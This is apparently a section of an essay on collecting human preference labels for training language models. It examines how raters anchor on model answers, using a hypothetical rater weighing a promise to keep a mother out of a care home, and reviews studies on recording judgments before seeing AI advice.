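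Developers also have a technical reason to prefer the model's own answers. The model might write Ruth's exact paragraph once in a trillion attempts, and under the training formula, a score 1 point above the default stance would raise that to fewer than three in a trillion. Her paragraph therefore matters only if the reward model learns from it to give higher scores to the promise-keeping answers that the model already writes. That will happen if the reward model learns to score her advice highly, but if it learns to score her style highly instead, the share of those answers will stay at about 4%.

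Direct preference optimization has no reward model and trains directly on the two texts in each comparison. When Ruth's paragraph loses, training makes the model less likely to produce a text it would almost never have written, so users may notice no difference. When both answers come from the model, training changes how likely it is to produce texts that users could receive.

Redrafting helps with this as well, if the model in training does the drafting. Its version of Ruth's advice will use words it might produce on its own, so a preference for that version should carry over more easily to its later answers. The developer would again rely on the model to make the case for the promise, but this time the model would have Ruth's reasons to work from.

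## Having raters judge before they see model answers

If Ruth reads two answers that release the daughter before she writes her advice, even one sentence of it may not be entirely her own. A developer can instead ask for her advice when she has seen only the prompt, so that her first judgment is unaided. She then sees the answers and can revise what she wrote.

### Three ways to record a first judgment

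The quickest design asks the rater for a verdict before showing the options. Ruth reads the care-home prompt and rates, from 0 to 100, how right it would be for the daughter to move her mother into a home. She enters 30, and the interface locks the number. She then sees the options, picks one as usual and rates the move again. The developer keeps both ratings with the label.

A second design asks raters to list criteria for a good answer to the prompt. Ruth might write "treat the promise as a real obligation" and "suggest ways to get help at home". Once the options appear, she marks which criteria each answer meets, and she can add, reword or drop criteria. The developer keeps both the original and the edited list.

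Ruth could also write the answer itself, in a sentence or a short paragraph. After reading the model's answers, she can edit her own or say that one of the model's is better. The developer keeps her first draft.

A verdict on a scale takes a few seconds and is easy to compare across raters, but the developer decides what the scale measures. A scale about the care home can't record a preference for a trial of respite care, and the wording of the question could sway the ratings. Criteria show what Ruth looks for besides a stance, which helps in spotting bundling. A written answer takes the longest but is the most informative, and it can supply the human stances that a developer needs for better option sets.

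None of these records is fully unaided, because raters have already seen answers to earlier prompts. After 100 pairs in a day, Ruth has read 200 answers, most of which probably take the model's default stance. Wiegmann and Meyer's experiments suggest that earlier options can affect later judgments. Developers could reduce this effect by collecting first judgments on a whole batch of prompts before showing any answers, though Ruth would have to reread each prompt when she compares the answers.

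### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice have a standard measure of how far a person moves. The weight on advice is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial rating, $A$ is the rating that the advice implies and $F$ is the final rating. Suppose the answers Ruth reads imply a rating of 80, and she moves from 30 to 55. She has covered 25 of the 50 points between her first rating and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully.

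*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, collects benchmarks for how far people move toward advice. They typically move about 30% of the way, but general practitioners who used AI to estimate cancer risk moved about 54%. Moving halfway, a weight of 0.5, is roughly rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel. That reasoning applies when there is a true value to estimate, as with a tumor or a price. Nobody can say what weight Ruth ought to give a model on the care-home question, so a weight of 0.5 there isn't by itself evidence of anchoring.

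The formula also requires somebody to decide what rating an answer implies, perhaps by asking separate readers. If they put it at 70 instead of 80, Ruth's weight rises to 0.63, and if they put it at 90, it falls to 0.42. When the first rating is close to the advice, a small change can produce an extreme weight. A rater who goes from 78 to 74 after reading an answer that implies 80 gets a weight of −2. If the first rating equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

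Researchers often clip weights to between 0 and 1, which hides any moves away from the advice. An alternative formula divides the size of the rater's move by that size plus the remaining distance from the final rating to the advice. It also gives 0.5 in Ruth's case. But if the answers had annoyed her and she had gone from 30 down to 10, the original formula would give −0.4 and the alternative 0.22, as if she had moved toward the advice.

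In preference comparisons, the researcher also has to subtract the drift of a control group that reads something unrelated. If similar raters in that group go from 30 to 35, the answers account for only 20 of Ruth's 25 points, and the weight is 0.4. When the two answers disagree, there is no single value of $A$, so the researcher can fit a regression that estimates separate weights for the rater's first rating and for each answer.

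### What happened when people decided first

Most of the evidence comes from people using AI advice on tasks with a correct answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's conclusions.

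Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own assessment. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analyzed 199 online participants who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photo of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others were given a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Depending on the version, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or ask to see the suggestion.

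| Measure | AI output from the start | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologists: accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Radiologists: average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Physicians: diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
| Physicians: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Meals, all three forcing designs: wrong suggestions followed | 64% | 48% |
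| Meals, all three forcing designs: right ingredient found | 56% | 57% |

The meal experiment shows the largest drop in reliance on the AI, but it is weak evidence for judging first because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them. The designs also only partly protected participants from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, 27% of the people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient, against 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% of those who had no AI. The improvement came mostly from people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants rated the forcing designs as more complex.

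The radiologists' two-point difference looks small partly because most of the 33 findings are absent from any given X-ray, so almost everyone agrees with the AI most of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just below and just above that threshold. These should look much alike on an X-ray, so a jump in diagnoses at the threshold mostly reflects the flag. The jump was 24 points for radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 points for those who decided first.

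A later, unplanned breakdown of the same data is more informative for moral questions. The difference came from findings on which radiologists were expected to disagree, where the rates were 73% and 64%. On the other findings it was close to zero. It was also small for life-threatening findings (67% and 65%). Judging first therefore seems likely to help most on contested moral questions, unless raters take them as seriously as a vet takes an emergency, which someone working through a long queue of prompts probably doesn't.

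Chance-corrected agreement among radiologists was 0.55 when they saw the AI's output from the start and 0.49 when they decided first. A developer who begins asking raters to judge before they see model answers might see agreement fall and conclude that the labels had become worse, when the raters had only become more independent.

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments. The physicians' three-point difference was not statistically significant, although those who saw the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. In both medical studies the AI scored at least as well as the people, so deferring to it usually helped. These null results are less relevant to labelling, because raters there are judging the model's answer, and a rater who defers to it isn't checking it.

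Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves. People who decide first can still benefit from good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with a model's help included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without help. The clinicians with help rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the model's.

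Judging first appears to add little time. The radiologists took no longer, and the physicians took 57 seconds (9%) longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. Giving a verdict on a moral question takes much less time than making a diagnosis. If ten raters judged each of 1,000 contested prompts and every verdict took 20 seconds, the verdicts would add about 56 hours of work.

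### Influence that remains after a first judgment

People who have already recorded a judgment can still shift toward an AI's answer when they see it. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a regression of the second estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With a ten-second countdown, the weights were nearly equal (0.50 and 0.48). The AI reduced the experts' average error. But in 38 of 560 aided judgments (7%), an expert who had originally put the image on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 cases, the AI corrected a mistake.

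This study didn't test judging first, because an estimate made two weeks earlier and no longer on the screen can do little to keep an expert from moving toward the AI's estimate. It also had no group that estimated twice without AI. Looking at an image again could move an expert toward the truth, and toward the AI's estimate when that estimate is good, so 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. But the experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, which a second look wouldn't explain.

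In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products three times in one sitting: after reading the product description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and after reading the other. The AI summaries shifted people's ratings even though everyone had already given one. The summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order.

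People usually care more about a promise to their mother than about garbage bags, so a first rating might hold better on moral questions. But the result suggests that a first judgment should come with some reasons. Ruth's rating might change less if she first read a few short pieces of advice from people with different views, or wrote down her own reasons, than if she only entered a number. Wang, Goyal and colleagues also found that participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Asking raters whether the model's answers swayed them therefore can't replace comparing their ratings from before and after they see those answers.

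An alternative is to give raters more time instead of asking for a first judgment. In Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people who saw an AI's prediction first relied on it less when they had longer to decide. In a second experiment, several ways of dividing up their time gave roughly the same overall performance. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, a forced delay did not reduce order effects on moral dilemmas, so extra time seems less promising than having raters record a judgment before they see the answers.

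A person's judgment can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but that answer was already in the conversation, and the transcripts suggested that it influenced the model anyway. Developers should therefore always hide the rater's first judgment from the model that writes the options. This is easy when the answers already exist, but harder when raters chat with a model live. If Ruth has just typed that promises to parents matter, both answers might agree with her, and she would again see only one side.

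### Criteria written before and after reading

People change their criteria once they see answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts and ten lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, along with five language models, to write criteria for a model's answer, first from the prompt alone and again after reading an answer. Experts tended to write criteria about facts and lasting understanding, often as soon as they had read the prompt, while lay users cared more about whether an answer was easy to use. After reading the answer, all three groups wrote criteria based on features it contained.

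In the care-home case, Ruth might start with the criterion "suggest ways to get help at home". After reading the dry answer, which lists things to check when visiting a care home, she might add "give a practical checklist for choosing a home". No answer that keeps the promise could meet this new criterion, even though it sounds neutral. If she scores the options against her list, she will mark down those that match her own view.

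Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, interpret the same kind of change more favorably. Nine practitioners who build products with language models used a tool that helped them write criteria and grade outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can settle all of the criteria before seeing outputs. On this view, a list written in advance is incomplete, and locking it would force raters to judge by standards they no longer held.

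Both accounts are plausible, and both can be true of the same rater. Ruth may also add "say something about the carer's own health" after reading the warm answer, because she hadn't thought of it. An answer that keeps the promise could easily meet that criterion by recommending a carer three mornings a week. A developer could therefore check each added criterion against well-written answers from several stances. A criterion that every stance can meet probably reflects something the rater learned about good advice, while one that only the default stance can meet favours that stance.

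Both studies were small and qualitative, and neither seems to have had a control group that wrote criteria twice without seeing any answers. People who think about a question again usually come up with something new, so some of the change in criteria probably didn't come from seeing the outputs. Nutrition and mathematics teaching also have professional standards that experts can apply from the prompt alone. Raters of moral advice may start with vaguer criteria, in which case they could both learn more from model answers and imitate them more.

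### Drawbacks of asking first

Raters can also anchor on their own first judgment. The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find decisions hard to reverse because they have already invested effort, dislike inconsistency, and look for evidence that they were right. Reopening a finished case also takes effort.

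The physicians were much more willing to revise. Their scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. The radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, whereas the physicians read a comparison of their reasoning with the model's, including criticism of both, and had to either revise or explicitly keep their answers. Raters who read paragraphs of advice are in a position more like the physicians', so they would probably be less stubborn than the radiologists.

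It is harder to say how stubborn a rater should be. Suppose similar raters end at 55 if they record a verdict first and at 65 if they don't. The ten-point gap could mean that recording a verdict protected the first group from undue influence, or that it made them resist good reasons. The earlier test, which compares a full argument with a bare recommendation, could distinguish these explanations. Recording a verdict works as intended if it reduces movement toward the recommendation much more than movement toward the argument. If it reduces both equally, it only makes people harder to persuade.

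Some raters have no view to record before they see the answers. Suppose a rater who has never thought about the question enters 50 because the form requires a number, then reads two answers at 80 and changes her rating to 80. Her weight on advice is 1, so she looks like the most anchored rater in the sample, though she had no initial opinion for the answers to change. If a fifth of raters were like her and the rest had a weight of 0.25, the average would be 0.4. A "no view yet" button would keep these raters separate, though how raters used it would depend on the instructions, as with a "both are bad" button.

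A more basic worry is that Ruth may also construct her first judgment from a few seconds of thought. The record of that judgment is still useful because the model's answers did not influence it.

Asking raters about the promise first also changes how they compare the answers, because the question directs their attention, as it did for Slovic's gamblers. A rater who has just given a verdict on the care home will probably pay more attention to each answer's advice and less to its tone. This might usefully reduce bundling, but the new labels wouldn't be directly comparable with older ones. For prompts about recipes or code, the extra question would only distract raters.

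### Which record to train on

When the two records differ, a developer should first ask why. The records, together with the stances on the screen, can help the developer tell apart distortions that can't be distinguished from a label alone. The table shows three cases in which Ruth picks the warm answer that releases the daughter.

| Ruth's rating, before and after | Stances on the screen | Likely explanation |
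|---|---|---|
| 30, then 30 | Both answers release the daughter | Omission |
| 30, then 30 | One releases her, one keeps the promise | Bundling |
| 30, then 55 | Both answers release the daughter | Anchoring or persuasion |

In the omission case, the label is still good evidence about tone, and the developer can train on it without much harm as long as nobody reads it as Ruth's opinion. The prompt should get a new set of options that includes her view. In the bundling case, training on the label would reward advice she rejects, so the developer could leave that comparison out until raters have seen the two stances in equally good prose. A small change in the ratings shouldn't count as a difference, given how much the scores in PRISM moved without any known influence.

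The third case, in which Ruth moves to 55, is the difficult one, and the right choice depends on what the labels are for. If raters are only extending the designers' judgments, in Coyne's sense, her later rating is usually better, because she has seen what good answers look like and can apply the designers' standards more precisely. If the labels are supposed to show what a community believes, her first rating is closer to the target, since most of the community has not read the model's advice.

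If raters have some authority to decide for the public, there is a good case for letting them change their minds, as jurors do after hearing both sides. A revised rating should replace the first one only if the rater saw competent answers for the main competing views. Ruth did not, because both answers she read favored release. The developer could show her a well-written answer that keeps the promise and ask again. If she stays near 55, there is more reason to use that rating than either earlier one. Averaging 30 and 55 would give 42.5, a view she never held, and would keep half of any shift caused by anchoring.

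First verdicts are also awkward to use as training data. Reward models learn from comparisons between texts, and a developer can't tell from a rating of 30 which of two texts Ruth would choose. The developer could assume that she prefers any answer in favor of keeping the promise to any answer in favor of release from it, but she might well reject a badly written answer that she agrees with. It would be better to use her verdict to decide which comparison to show her next.

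The verdicts are probably more valuable for testing the trained model, because they avoid the bias that anchoring can introduce into both training and test labels. If 300 raters judged the care-home question before reading anything and 40% wanted the promise kept, the margin of error would be about six points either way. A model that recommended keeping the promise in 4% of its answers would be far outside that range. The developer would then know about the gap, and might have good reasons for it.

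Because a first judgment takes little time and is easy to ignore later, a developer could start recording it before deciding how to use it. A rater can't give one after reading the answers.
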